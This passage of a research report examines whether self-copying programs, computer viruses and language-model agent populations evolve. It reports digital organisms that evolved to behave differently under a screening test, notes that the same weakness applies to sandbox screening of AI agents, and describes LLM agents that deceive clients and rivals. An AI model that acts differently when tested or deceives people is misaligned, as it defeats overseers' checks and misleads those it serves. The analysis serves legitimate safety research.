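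The descendant's copying loop had also changed. The ancestor copies one instruction per pass through the loop, which takes ten steps. The descendant copies three per pass in 18 steps, which programmers call unrolling the loop. Three of those 18 steps are needed only to correct for the false size. Because the descendant gets double the processor time, it copies each instruction in the equivalent of three steps, compared with the ancestor's ten.

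The padded program resembles the hypothetical agent that claimed 30 requests and used 10. Ray's rule rewarded programs for the space they held, on the assumption that they would hold only what they needed. Selection favoured a variant that held more than it needed, without any program having to learn how the rule worked.

### Paying programs to compute

Ray wrote that Tierra's programs "do no useful work", and proposed inserting useful code into them and rewarding its results with processor time. Avida, a later system, uses the same kind of reward. According to course slides from the University of Washington, Avida differs from Tierra mainly in that its organisms sit on a two-dimensional grid, they affect only their nearest neighbours, and the experimenter can add fitness functions that increase reproduction.

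*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) explains that an organism in Avida that performs extra computations receives more execution time, so it runs all its code faster, including the code that copies it. In terms of the worker model, the experimenter sets r.

The extra processor time an organism gets for performing a computation has to make up for the time it spends copying the instructions involved. Suppose an organism needs 80 instructions to copy itself and carries 20 more that perform a computation, and that copying time is proportional to length. If the computation doubles its processor time, the organism copies itself 1.6 times as fast as a variant without the computation. If the computation brings no extra processor time, that variant copies itself 1.25 times as fast as the organism and takes over.

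An unrewarded function decays even when longer programs are at no disadvantage. Selection no longer removes organisms with a broken version of the function, so copying errors accumulate in it. If one copy in 20 breaks the function and no later error repairs it, only about 8% of lineages still have it after 50 generations (0.95^50). Mutation bias thus eliminates the function even though no variant gains by losing it.

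Complex functions can evolve in Avida when the simpler functions they build on already bring an advantage. Rewarding only the complex function is not always enough, because selection then doesn't preserve the intermediate steps any more than it does other unrewarded code.

### Organisms that passed a test for slow copying

Charles Ofria, one of Avida's developers, wanted to know how organisms evolve to withstand a high mutation rate. But because they were rewarded for computation, the organisms also kept evolving to perform more tasks, which made them copy faster. To separate the two effects, he tried to block every mutation that increased the rate of copying.

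*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that paused whenever a mutation occurred and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. This should have stopped copying rates from rising. They stayed level at first, but then began to rise again.

The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, but the inputs in the main environment varied. The organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, so they looked harmless in the test while copying quickly everywhere else.

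Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the rewarded tasks at random, so one that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test. The system tested a mutant only when the mutation occurred, so a variant that passed once could pass its advantage on to unmutated copies without another test.

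For his final remedy, he dropped the separate test. Instead, he tracked copying rates along each line of descent and removed, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. According to the account, this worked. Selection now acted on the same behaviour that he measured, so an organism could no longer gain by acting differently during a test.

The organisms did not need to detect a threat for this to happen. The test deleted variants that copied faster under all conditions and spared those that copied faster only under some. It therefore favored variants whose copying speed depended on the difference between the two environments, whatever that difference was. Reasoning and training don't explain the result either, because these organisms had neither.

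The evidence is a researcher's recollection. Lehman and colleagues asked for such stories on mailing lists and selected from 90 submissions. They describe the collection as fact-checked, but the account of Ofria's test doesn't include copying rates, the number of runs or the code of an organism that stopped copying. The account is good evidence that this can happen, but little evidence of how often it does.

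### Copiers from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a self-copying program that a person wrote. Other researchers have looked for self-copying programs in random code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza found self-replicating programs in the language Lisp by random search and then evolved them further.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The programs used an extended version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the system joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair as a single program and split it again. A program could therefore overwrite its partner, but nothing rewarded it for doing so.

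Copiers took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds, and about as often without background mutation. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues stopped the runs after 128 rounds, copiers had taken over in only 3 of 1,000, so copiers can rarely have been there from the beginning. The researchers concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several members of the same team, qualifies this conclusion. The original experiments detected a copier only after it had filled the soup. For the follow-up, the researchers built a direct test for copying, so they could measure when the first copier appeared. In the interacting soup, they tested about 5 million programs, on average, before finding one. With purely random programs, they needed 29 million. That fell to 450,000 when they made half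 of the random bytes instructions, and to 94,000 after a further small adjustment.

Interaction is thus not an especially good way to produce copiers, but copiers need it to spread, since a program cannot replace another without interacting with it. When Knierim and colleagues stopped programs from building up long stretches of copied code, copiers still appeared but did not take over.

No self-copying program emerged in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues managed to write in it was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte copier, but none emerged there either. When the researchers put a copier in by hand, its copies often took over the pool of programs quickly. A low chance of a copier arising by itself is therefore little protection where somebody can write one.

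### Tasks and costs in 32-byte programs

The Google team's next system, described in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), rewarded programs for completing tasks. It started with 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor emulated in software. The researchers divided the programs among 32 grids, or niches, and gave each niche a polynomial to compute.

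In each round, a program first runs alone on three sample inputs. If all its answers are right, its chance of being selected to interact with a partner is 100%, minus any deduction for running time. Otherwise, its chance is 30%. Correct answers only give a program more opportunities to copy itself, and a program without copying code eventually gets overwritten.

The first successful copiers were long chains of paired instructions, each of which copied two bytes, and they needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves. As they spread, they displaced programs that could solve tasks, and the number of tasks solved fell. Later, a different design took over, based on LDIR, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. This design took up only a few bytes and left room for arithmetic, and the number of tasks solved recovered and then grew.

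The compact copiers also withstood mutation better, so they took over even when tasks had no effect on interactions, though tasks made this happen sooner. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and its close relatives from the language, a more elaborate copying loop evolved instead. This loop consistently took over with tasks, but without them the transition was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

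Running time had a price too. For a program that passed the test, the chance of an interaction was

p = 1 − C × k/512

where k is the average number of steps it used in the test, 512 is the maximum and C is the size of the penalty. At the highest setting, C = 0.7, a program that solved the task in 100 steps had a chance of about 86%. One that used all 512 steps had 30%, no better than a program that failed.

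The penalty didn't change how often solutions emerged, but it made them faster. Programs evolved to execute a HALT instruction as soon as they had the answer. In a minority of runs, they halted only during the test. The test placed one of 16 possible input numbers, all but one of them nonzero, in a part of the processor called register D, which always held zero during interactions. Some programs halted if register D was not zero and otherwise carried on, so they saved steps in the test and still copied themselves when they had a partner.

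Like Ofria's organisms, the Z80 programs in effect stopped copying under test. The cases differ in that the Z80 programs did the work the test required and concealed no forbidden ability. But in both, the test affected reproduction, and an incidental signal distinguished it from everything else. Across 100 Z80 runs at each of eight penalty settings, conditional halting became more common as the penalty rose, though the correlation was weak (0.21).

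In another comparison, the system copied programs automatically, and the population solved more of the harder tasks than when programs had to copy themselves. The programs could use all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and their offspring inherited that code intact. Code for self-copying leaves less room for anything else, at least when a program's length is fixed.

### Why the novelty levelled off

Ray hoped that Tierra would lead to something like the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago, but it didn't. In runs that favoured short programs, lengths fell quickly and then stopped at 22, 27 or 30 instructions, depending on the run, however long he let them continue. The programs that stopped at 30 were not the best possible, but apparently no small change could improve them.

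Tierra's physical environment also left programs little to adapt to. It contains two resources, processor time and memory, and both are nearly uniform. Once a program can copy itself in very few steps, it can adapt further only to other programs, which Ray considered the main source of new strategies. In one test he started with 20 sizes of host and found only eight left after 30 million instructions. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 sizes remained, including the parasite. But programs in Tierra have only a few ways to affect each other, and most of the strategies in the table are variations on capturing a processor or a piece of copying code.

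Avida gives programs more to adapt to, because the experimenter can reward them for additional computations. These computations are still finite in number, and once a lineage performs all of them, it can improve only by using fewer instructions or making fewer harmful errors. This suggests that the limit on adaptation depends on what the designers put into the world as well as on the programs.

The Z80 study supports that explanation. Populations devoted to a single task solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even with 32 times as many programs per task as in the divided system. With 32 tasks and occasional contact between niches, solutions to easy polynomials became starting points for harder ones, but too much contact was harmful. Cicala and colleagues attribute the remaining limit on what programs could solve partly to their 32-byte maximum length and partly to their inability to solve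 a task together. Yet with 64 niches, programs of the same length evolved solutions for polynomials up to the sixth degree, so a more varied environment allowed programs to solve harder tasks without more memory.

In Tierra runs that favoured neither short nor long programs, program lengths stayed in the eighties for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Then, within another 1 or 2 million, programs of about 400 to 800 instructions took over. Someone who stopped watching after the first billion could have wrongly concluded that evolution had finished.

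Some researchers think evolution in a closed world need not plateau. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007), in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, report open-ended growth of complexity in a simulation of digital predators and prey. They attribute it to genetic operations that work the same way at any level of complexity. Growth in complexity is not quite the same as a steady supply of new strategies, but the result is a reason not to assume that every closed world will plateau as Tierra did.

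### From closed worlds to deployed software

A closed simulated world is good for establishing causes. Dolson and Ofria (2021) recommend digital organisms to ecologists because feedback loops and chance events make natural ecosystems hard to analyze, and many ecological processes are too slow or too widespread for a controlled experiment. In a simulation, researchers can repeat a run with one rule changed, record every ancestor and, as Avida's users do, disable single instructions to see what each one does. They can therefore trace the origin of Tierra's parasite entirely to a flipped bit and Ray's rules.

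The rates at which strategies evolved are much harder to transfer to deployed agents. The main series of strategies in Tierra took about a billion executed instructions to evolve. Even at the ancestor's copying speed, that is enough for more than a million copies, and Ray had chosen an error rate that kept producing new variants. Pilgrim and colleagues' market, with 20 language-model agents and 25 rounds, could have replaced at most 500 agents. A population of deployed agents may never go through enough generations to evolve a strategy that needs several rare changes in a row, although one that needs a single likely change could appear early, as the parasite did.

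Tierra's language, unlike ordinary machine code, was designed to tolerate random changes, so Tierra is weak evidence of how often a mutated worm would still run. A language model's prompt tolerates changes better than either, since most rewordings still produce a working agent. A model that rewrites a prompt also doesn't change it at random, so useful variants could be more or less common than with bit flips.

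These worlds also lack people who respond. Ray did not patch the ancestor when parasites appeared, and there were no users to report them to an administrator. Ofria did intervene, and his experience bears most directly on deployed software. Each time he changed the test, the population evolved under the new rule, until he measured copying where it took place. Screening agents in a sandbox (an isolated test system) has the same weakness if the agents vary, copy themselves and receive any input that differs between the sandbox and normal use. Neither Avida nor the Z80 programs show how quickly a population would come to depend on that difference.

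## Do computer viruses and worms evolve after release?

Computer viruses and worms copy themselves on machines that nobody set up for evolution. Unlike a worm, a virus attaches to a file and spreads when someone opens or runs that file. Both have spread in ways their authors didn't plan, but this can have causes other than selection. Two famous early worms spread out of control, one because of a fault and the other because of a design error.

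### Two worms that spread too far

*The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes worms that did useful work on idle computers at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 machines on one network. Each worm consisted of segments, one per machine, and each segment stored the number of machines the worm should occupy. If a segment stopped communicating, the others found an idle machine and had it load the program over the network.

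One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and by morning dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever someone restarted a machine's memory test, the machine became available again, so the worm loaded its program there and the machine crashed again. This left the worm still one segment short, so it kept searching for machines. Shoch and Hupp stopped it with an emergency signal they had built in, but it left 100 crashed machines around the building.

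Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of their program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code failed. That would be a mutation, but one with a fitness of zero, because each machine that received the damaged program crashed before it could pass the program on. The crashes spread through the rule for replacing missing segments, which Shoch and Hupp had written themselves.

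Their worms could also multiply without any corruption. If a temporary network failure separated the two segments of a worm, each segment treated the other as lost and replaced it. When the connection came back, there were two worms. The copies were identical, so there was no variation for selection to act on.

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris expected administrators to fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He underestimated how often copies would reach the same machine. After 70 "yes" answers, for example, this rule would add about ten copies. The combined load of the extra copies brought many machines to a standstill.

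Morris didn't intend this result, but it came from a design error in a rule he wrote. Every copy followed the same rule, and no variant displaced another.

### How macro viruses changed without an author

The word-processor viruses of the 1990s are a better candidate for evolution. A macro is a small program stored in a document, usually to automate a routine task. According to *Throwback Thursday* (Muttik, 1999), macro viruses appeared around 1995, numbered about 5,000 by September 1999, and were the most prevalent viruses in the field. A typical Microsoft Word virus consisted of several macros. When someone opened an infected document, the macros copied themselves into Word's global template, a file that Word loads every time it starts, and from there into other documents.

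Word macro viruses could survive a lot of damage. The antivirus researcher Vesselin Bontchev explains in *Macro Virus Identification Problems* that Word interpreted macros as it ran them, so a damaged line did no harm until Word reached it. Many viruses also told Word to continue after an error. The copying commands took up only a few lines, which random damage would usually miss. Virus writers often pasted the same copying code into several macros, more from laziness than foresight in Bontchev's view, so a virus could lose one macro and still spread.

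New variants arose in several ways:

- **Corruption.** Chess, in *Mushy Mutating Macros*, attributes virtually all of the more than 70 variants of the NPad virus to simple corruption. About half of NPad's 100 lines were a payload that rarely ran, so errors there did not stop it from spreading.
- **Loss.** A bug in the Rapi virus left some of its macros behind when a user saved a document in a certain way. The smaller set still spread, and soon shrank again to a third form that was stable.
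- **Acquisition.** Many viruses copied macros by name, so they could pick up an unrelated macro that happened to have the right name. The Cebu virus simply copied every macro in a document. One of Bontchev's customers tried to remove it with ScanProt, Microsoft's own antivirus macros, and ended up with ScanProt's macros all over his documents.
- **Recombination.** Two viruses on one computer could exchange macros and produce a new set that worked. Antivirus researchers called this mating, and Muttik reports that such mixtures "replicate happily".

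Antivirus programs accidentally created variants too. The Dzt virus had two macros, each able to spread alone. A program that did not recognise Dzt could misidentify one of its macros as part of another virus and delete only that one. The remaining macro was a working virus, Dzt.B.

All these variants passed on their changes, because Bontchev counts a set of macros as a virus only if its copies can make further copies. Macro viruses therefore met Lewontin's conditions of variation and heredity. His remaining condition is that the differences affect how well the viruses spread.

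### Did any variant spread because it had changed?

A virus can have many variants even if none is better adapted than the original. The seventy forms of NPad show that copying often went wrong, but not that any of them spread better than the original. A variant can also become common through mutation bias. Rapi could lose macros through its bug but had no comparable way to regain them, so its smallest form would accumulate even if it spread no faster than the others.

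Figures from the time are too coarse to settle the matter. A table for December 1996 in the trade journal Virus Bulletin (1997) lists 54 incidents of Concept.A, 21 of NPad and 9 of Wazzu.A. It counts all forms of NPad together, so readers cannot compare the corrupted forms with the original. The WildList (1997), a register of viruses found on users' computers, included a virus in its main list only if at least two participants reported it. The list can show that a variant was circulating, but not that it was becoming more common relative to related variants.

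Wazzu.A is the best example of a change that helped a virus. Word 97 could not run macros written in the older language, so Microsoft included a converter that translated them automatically, including viruses. The official release refused to convert several widespread viruses, but an earlier test version lacked this check. *The Macro Virus infestation* traces the Word 97 form of Wazzu.A to somebody who opened and saved an infected document, probably with the test version. The converted virus then spread around the world from that one document.

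The old form could not run in Word 97, but the translated form could, even on machines with the official release, because only the converter checked for known viruses. The change comes close to an emergent adaptation, since no virus writer made it and later copies inherited it.

However, the useful part of the change was designed. Microsoft's engineers had written the converter to keep old macros working, and it kept Wazzu working too. Selection may have favoured the converted virus in Word 97, but the working translation didn't come from selection among many broken ones.

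Other converted viruses had little success. In *The "Pros" and "Cons" of WordBasic Virus Upconversion*, Bontchev counted 2,143 known Word macro viruses in July 1998, of which only 94 had known converted forms. In one passage he says the WildList recorded five converted viruses in circulation, and in another he says two. He concludes that converted viruses posed no significant threat. Random corruption produced new variants much more often than conversion did.

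A variant could also gain an advantage by escaping antivirus software. *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) describes a corrupted form of the Windows virus CIH that most scanners missed. The corruption had changed non-essential code and left the virus able to copy itself. If scanners removed the original but missed this form, they would have selected for it. The paper does not report how far the variant spread afterwards.

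Chess imagines the same process with Dzt. If a popular antivirus program recognised only one of its two macros, a copy that lost that macro would outlast the complete virus, at least until the next update. In another example, a virus displays a silly message every March, which prompts people to remove it. A harmless macro with the same name then overwrites the macro that displays the message, and the quieter virus survives longer. Both mechanisms are plausible, but Chess presents them only as possibilities, and he did not expect evolution to play a dominant role in the future of macro viruses.

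Good evidence of selection would be a series of counts in which the altered form became more common relative to the original while scanners missed it, and lost that advantage once the scanners were updated. Antivirus makers could keep the advantage short by basing detection on the macros that a virus needed for copying, so that changes elsewhere in the virus would not prevent detection. Bontchev recommends doing this for Cebu, then removing every macro in the document.

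The CAP virus shows how an unplanned property can help a virus without any variant replacing another. Its author, a 14-year-old in Venezuela, tried to stop it from picking up other programs' macros but failed because of a quirk in Word. CAP therefore turned up in many different combinations of macros, and for months most antivirus products could not remove it properly. Bontchev gives this as one reason why it spread around the world within weeks. The other reasons were properties that were deliberate or at least built in. CAP worked in every language version of Word and lacked a symptom that gave away many other macro viruses. All copies of CAP shared the tendency to vary, so its success doesn't show that one combination outcompeted the rest.

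### Why ordinary malware lacks useful variation

Most malware is machine code, which is much more brittle than a macro. Ray avoided machine code in Tierra partly for that reason. Virus writers also kept their programs small, so nearly every byte mattered. Chess observes that machine-code viruses hardly ever changed by accident, and the few that did usually stopped working.

Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate that, with the standard instruction set of personal computers, only a fraction of a percent of a program's code can change without breaking the program. In languages designed for digital organisms, several percent to tens of percent of mutations leave the program working. They cite research suggesting that evolution works best when 10% to 40% of mutations are neutral, because a lineage can then accumulate harmless changes until one becomes useful in combination with another.

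The gap between machine-code and macro viruses grows with each additional change. Suppose a random error leaves a machine-code virus working one time in 200 and a macro virus like NPad one time in two. If errors are independent, the machine-code virus still works after two errors one time in 40,000, and the macro virus one time in four. An adaptation that needs several changes is therefore extremely unlikely to arise in ordinary machine code, even before considering whether those changes are useful.

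Iliopoulos and colleagues argue that malware has replication and selection but lacks variation in what it does. Attackers produced over 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as the researchers knew, people had engineered all of them. The attackers behind the Storm worm, for instance, regularly altered the features that scanners might recognise.

Some virus writers automated part of this work with a polymorphic engine, a routine that changes the appearance of each new copy so that scanners don't detect it. Iliopoulos and colleagues call the result cryptic variation, because the copies look different but do the same thing. A scanner that detects their behaviour catches them all.

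The disguise is designed, because the virus's author wrote the engine for this purpose and the first copy can already use it. A built-in source of variation does not by itself rule out evolution, since Ray also built one into Tierra. But his bit flips could change what a program did, whereas an engine must preserve the virus's behaviour. And if the engine picks a new disguise for every copy, the offspring of a copy that escapes a scanner are no more likely to escape than any others. Heritability (h² in the breeder's equation) is then close to zero, so successful disguises don't accumulate.

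Iliopoulos and colleagues go too far, however, when they claim that viruses can never differ in fitness without differing in function. Their own CIH example differed only in non-essential code, yet most scanners missed it. When scanners identify viruses by appearance, an inherited change in appearance can affect survival without giving the virus any new ability.

They also argue that malware could evolve new abilities if it varied by taking in whole pieces of working code, since this is more likely than random bit changes to leave it functional. The proposal is theoretical, and they acknowledge that self-evolving malware had not yet appeared. Macro viruses that picked up other programs' macros offer some support for it, although many of those macros were useless to the virus.

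Their estimate of how fast computer viruses evolve is harder to accept. A population of bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to use a new food source, and they expect computer viruses to go through that many within weeks. To do so in four weeks, a virus would need a new generation about every 77 seconds. A macro virus spreads only when people open and exchange documents, and at one generation a day it would need 86 years. A worm that spreads by itself could be much faster, but it would still need useful variation and would have to survive attempts to remove it.

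Malware can now adjust to its surroundings without selection among inherited variants. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) presents a research worm that uses a language model to reason about each machine and change its approach.

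## What have populations of language-model agents evolved in experiments?

A worm that reasons about each machine it reaches can change its approach without selection. So to isolate the effect of selection on language-model agents, an experimenter has to keep them from working out the best behaviour themselves. Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment comes closest to this, because its agents had no information to adapt to during a run.

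### Two payment rules and a control

Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model made by Anthropic. In each round, all 20 agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The first agents' prompts were 20 rewrites of a two-sentence instruction to answer arithmetic questions and submit the number through a tool.

Both markets paid 100 units of currency for any submitted answer. The token market charged 1 unit per token, while the accuracy market fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer. The replacement for a bankrupt agent started with 1,000 units.

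In the neutral control, there was no money, and the experimenters replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. They ran each condition ten times, using the same ten sets of problems. The table gives averages over those runs.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Agents replaced per round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Largest lineage's share |
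|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 0.74 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.99 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 2 | 6.7 | 32% |

Rewriting alone may account for part of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market, because accuracy also rose in the control, although not significantly (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests). The market still ended significantly higher than the control, by 27 points (p = 0.041). Token use did not differ significantly between the two.

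The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, where accuracy and token use fell. Both rose in the control, and the differences were significant (p = 0.005 and p = 0.002).

### The bankruptcy arithmetic

In the token market, an agent that uses T tokens a round has a balance of 1,000 + n(100 − T) after n rounds. An agent that used 309 tokens a round, the market's first average, would go bankrupt in the fifth round, and one that used 160, the final average, would go bankrupt in the seventeenth. An agent that uses under 100 tokens a round never goes bankrupt. Because the experiment lasted only 25 rounds, a founder that used up to 140 would also have survived to the end.

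In the accuracy market, a right answer earned 100 units and a wrong one lost 400, so an agent broke even at 80% accuracy. An agent that was always wrong went bankrupt in its third round. At the initial accuracy of 37%, the average loss was 215 units a round, close to the average loss of 209 in the token market.

The two markets began with similar losses. By the end of one, few agents were still going bankrupt, because an agent with 94% accuracy gains 70 units a round on average. In the token market, an agent with average token use was still losing 60 units a round at the end. That population had probably not settled, so token use might have fallen further in a longer experiment.

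Agents that went bankrupt were removed, and each replacement's prompt came from one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round. In the token market, these were the five with the shortest answers. An agent using 20 tokens and one using 120 would both have lasted 25 rounds, but the first was much more likely to have its prompt copied.

These changes needed few replacements. The token market replaced about 50 agents per run, and the accuracy market replaced about 18, fewer than the number of agents it started with. A single rewrite by a language model can turn a prompt that asks for careful working into one that forbids it, whereas Tierra's programs mostly changed one bit at a time.

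### Why accuracy fell with token use

Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 among the 1,751 agents, so token use statistically accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in accuracy (0.82² ≈ 0.67).

The likely cause is that the model needs to write out its steps to do a long multiplication. Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. The model therefore had to write the steps in the response itself, where a prompt could suppress them.

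The prompts that evolved in the token market bluntly discouraged writing, with the lines "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Prompts in the accuracy market instructed agents to work step by step and check their calculations. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the cost of tokens. It produced some prompts that happened to discourage writing, and selection kept them. In terms of the breeder's equation, accuracy fell because it covaried with token use.

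Charging for tokens might not make other agents less accurate. An agent with a calculator, for example, could answer correctly in very few tokens.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder. This happened in none of the control runs, although they replaced about as many agents. When one founder's descendants take over, any harmless quirk in its prompt can spread too, unless a later rewrite removes it.

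### What the market leaves out

The experiment used one model and one kind of task. In a pilot, Pilgrim and colleagues also adjusted the rewriting instruction, the population size and the number of rounds. The agents did not trade or communicate. The experimenters did all the copying, so the agents were not self-replicating by this report's definition. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic measure of fitness.

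They argue that it still captures what happens when people try several prompts, drop those that do badly and copy those that do well. The comparison is fair, but most firms would soon notice a calculator that is wrong nine times out of ten, so the collapse in accuracy is most relevant to work that nobody checks.

The experiments did not include a market that charged for both errors and tokens. If the two rules were simply combined, an agent with the accuracy market's final averages would lose 373 units a round. A mixed market would therefore have to pay more per answer, and the amount would determine whether careful agents could survive.

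An earlier experiment shows why a neutral control is useful. As Pilgrim and colleagues describe it, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had agents play a game about giving to others for ten generations. The better half of each generation survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after receiving the survivors' advice. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased with GPT-4o and did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5. The agents knew the rules, and the experiment had no control for mutation bias, so selection, the agents' reasoning and a bias in how they rewrote strategies could all have contributed.

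### Tiny models that copy themselves

Hintze had the models do more of the copying. In his main population, each very small model wrote its genome, a text that the surrounding system ran as a program to train the model's successor. The system then sampled text from the successor, but it did not write or repair any genome.

He deliberately started with a poor copier, which made an exact copy of its genome only about 5.5% of the time. The genome included 48 lines that set the size of the network, the speed of learning and the length of training. An error in one of these lines changed a setting slightly instead of breaking the program.

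Each of the 100 organisms in a generation received a computing budget of 40 TFLOP (40 trillion arithmetic operations). It used part of this for its own training and 1 TFLOP for each offspring. The system then drew the next generation at random from all the offspring.

Two mutations spread through the population:

| Variant | Training cost, TFLOP | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
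| After the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| After the second mutation | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation made training require more resources, so its carrier had fewer offspring than the ancestor. The mutation spread anyway because far more of those offspring could reproduce. After 16 generations, on average, 92% of a working organism's offspring were exact copies.

Each mutation had deleted a line break and joined two of the settings lines, so the program skipped both. No one had written the resulting settings, and they spread because they helped the organisms that had them copy themselves. They are an emergent adaptation, though the organisms did no work besides copying.

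Hintze also followed single lineages, continuing each time from the fittest child. In one, fitness depended on copying accurately and with little computation. The computation needed per copy fell from 60 to 0.0026 TFLOP, and the model lost its attention layer, the component that relates different parts of a text to each other. A model can memorise a fixed text without attention, but it needs attention or something similar for most other uses of language.

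In another lineage, fitness depended only on an agent's score in a game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. A 64-letter table in the genome controlled the agent. Within 107 steps, the score rose from 47.5% to 100%. Meanwhile, a mutation doubled the resources each copy required, and selection did not remove it because resource use did not affect fitness.

Organisms that inherited mutated weights adapted much less. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, and the average game score of working organisms rose from 50% to only 57–60%. Most populations at the highest rate died out. The weights produced text that contained more copying code than game-controller code, so mutations that changed the text usually damaged the copying.

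None of these experiments had a neutral control, but unselected text in the same genomes drifted, which gives a partial comparison. For the game, Hintze also simulated 30 lineages in which an ordinary program mutated the controller, and they improved about as fast, so the language model seems to have added little to the search beyond variation. The evidence for selection on copying accuracy is stronger, though it comes from one population, because he identified both mutations and measured how many exact copies their carriers made.

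### Agents that choose to reproduce

In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, agents decide when to reproduce. Each run begins with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid, all using the same language model. Agents must collect food for energy, and they die when they run out of energy or after 100 steps.

Offspring inherit their parent's scores for personality traits such as openness and dominance. Each score runs from −1 to 1 and has a 50% chance of changing by a small random amount at each birth. The agents can also leave texts on the grid for others to read, edit and reuse, so the texts could change over generations too.

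Agents wrote food maps, rules for sharing energy, guides for different personalities and rival political manifestos, and these texts clearly spread. In the standard condition, the longest chain of texts building on earlier ones averaged 175 links. Another language model reconstructed these chains, so the numbers depend on its judgement. The agents also understood what they read and chose what to reuse, which makes it hard to separate selection among texts from the agents' reasoning.

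There is less evidence for selection among the agents. The reported results cover survival, social groups and texts, but not whether the average personality scores shifted over the generations. Even a large shift could be the result of random drift. The standard condition lasted 1,671 steps on average, which requires at least 16 generations. Mutations have a standard deviation of 0.3 and affect each score in half of all births, so after 16 generations a score would typically have moved by √(16 × 0.5 × 0.3²), or about 0.85. That is a large change on a scale from −1 to 1, although the calculation ignores those limits.

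The researchers ran eight conditions five times each, but none was a neutral control in which deaths and births were random. One condition removed the personality scores. Its texts were about as complex as those in the standard condition, so complex texts apparently did not require inherited personality differences.

Another comparison bears on persistence and productivity:

| Condition | Average steps before the run ended | Average texts per agent |
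|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No motivation in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents cannot read the texts | 2,251 | 3.29 |

The agents with the creative prompt wrote the most but rarely collected food or reproduced. Since no agent could live longer than 100 steps, their populations died out at about the time the last founders would have died of old age. Selection could not easily have saved them, because the instruction to be creative was in a system prompt that every agent shared, so no variant without it could take over. If the instruction had varied between agents and passed from parent to offspring, lineages that spent less time writing would probably have lasted longer.

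Training may also explain the most cooperative-looking results. Agents shared energy more often than they fought, and *TerraLingua* attributes this to how developers train language models. Deception was rare, but one agent put up a sign falsely warning that food was scarce in the south. It wrote in its notes that it wanted to keep others away and leave itself a clear path. That agent's reasoning is enough to explain the deception without selection.

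### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Deception* that agents under competition evolve to deceive. In their contest, two agents bid for a job. Each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o played the client and chose between the agents based on what they said. Another instance of GPT-4o saw the private profiles and counted false claims. The contest covered 50 jobs, and six language models took turns as bidders.

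After a session, an agent reviewed the transcript, including its opponent's moves and its own rewards, then drew a lesson and rewrote its instructions. The experiment allowed one such rewrite. The change came from reflection rather than selection, because there was no population in the experiment, and agents were not removed or copied according to their success.

When the instructions did not mention deception, the six models' win rates still rose substantially after the rewrite, from 2–10% of bids to 20–48%. The share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 36–64% to 48–78%.

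But even before the rewrite, the agents made at least one false claim in 84–94% of sessions. More frequent deception doesn't fully explain the wins, since explicit permission to deceive made false claims more frequent in single-round bidding but barely changed the win rates. The rewritten instructions may have made the bids more persuasive in other ways.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that resists invasion by rare alternatives once nearly everyone uses it. Testing this would require putting a few honest agents into a mostly deceptive population and seeing whether they spread. A single rewrite by each agent cannot show it. In the "neutral" version of their experiment, nobody told the agents whether to favour honesty or deception as they reflected, but that does not make it a neutral control.

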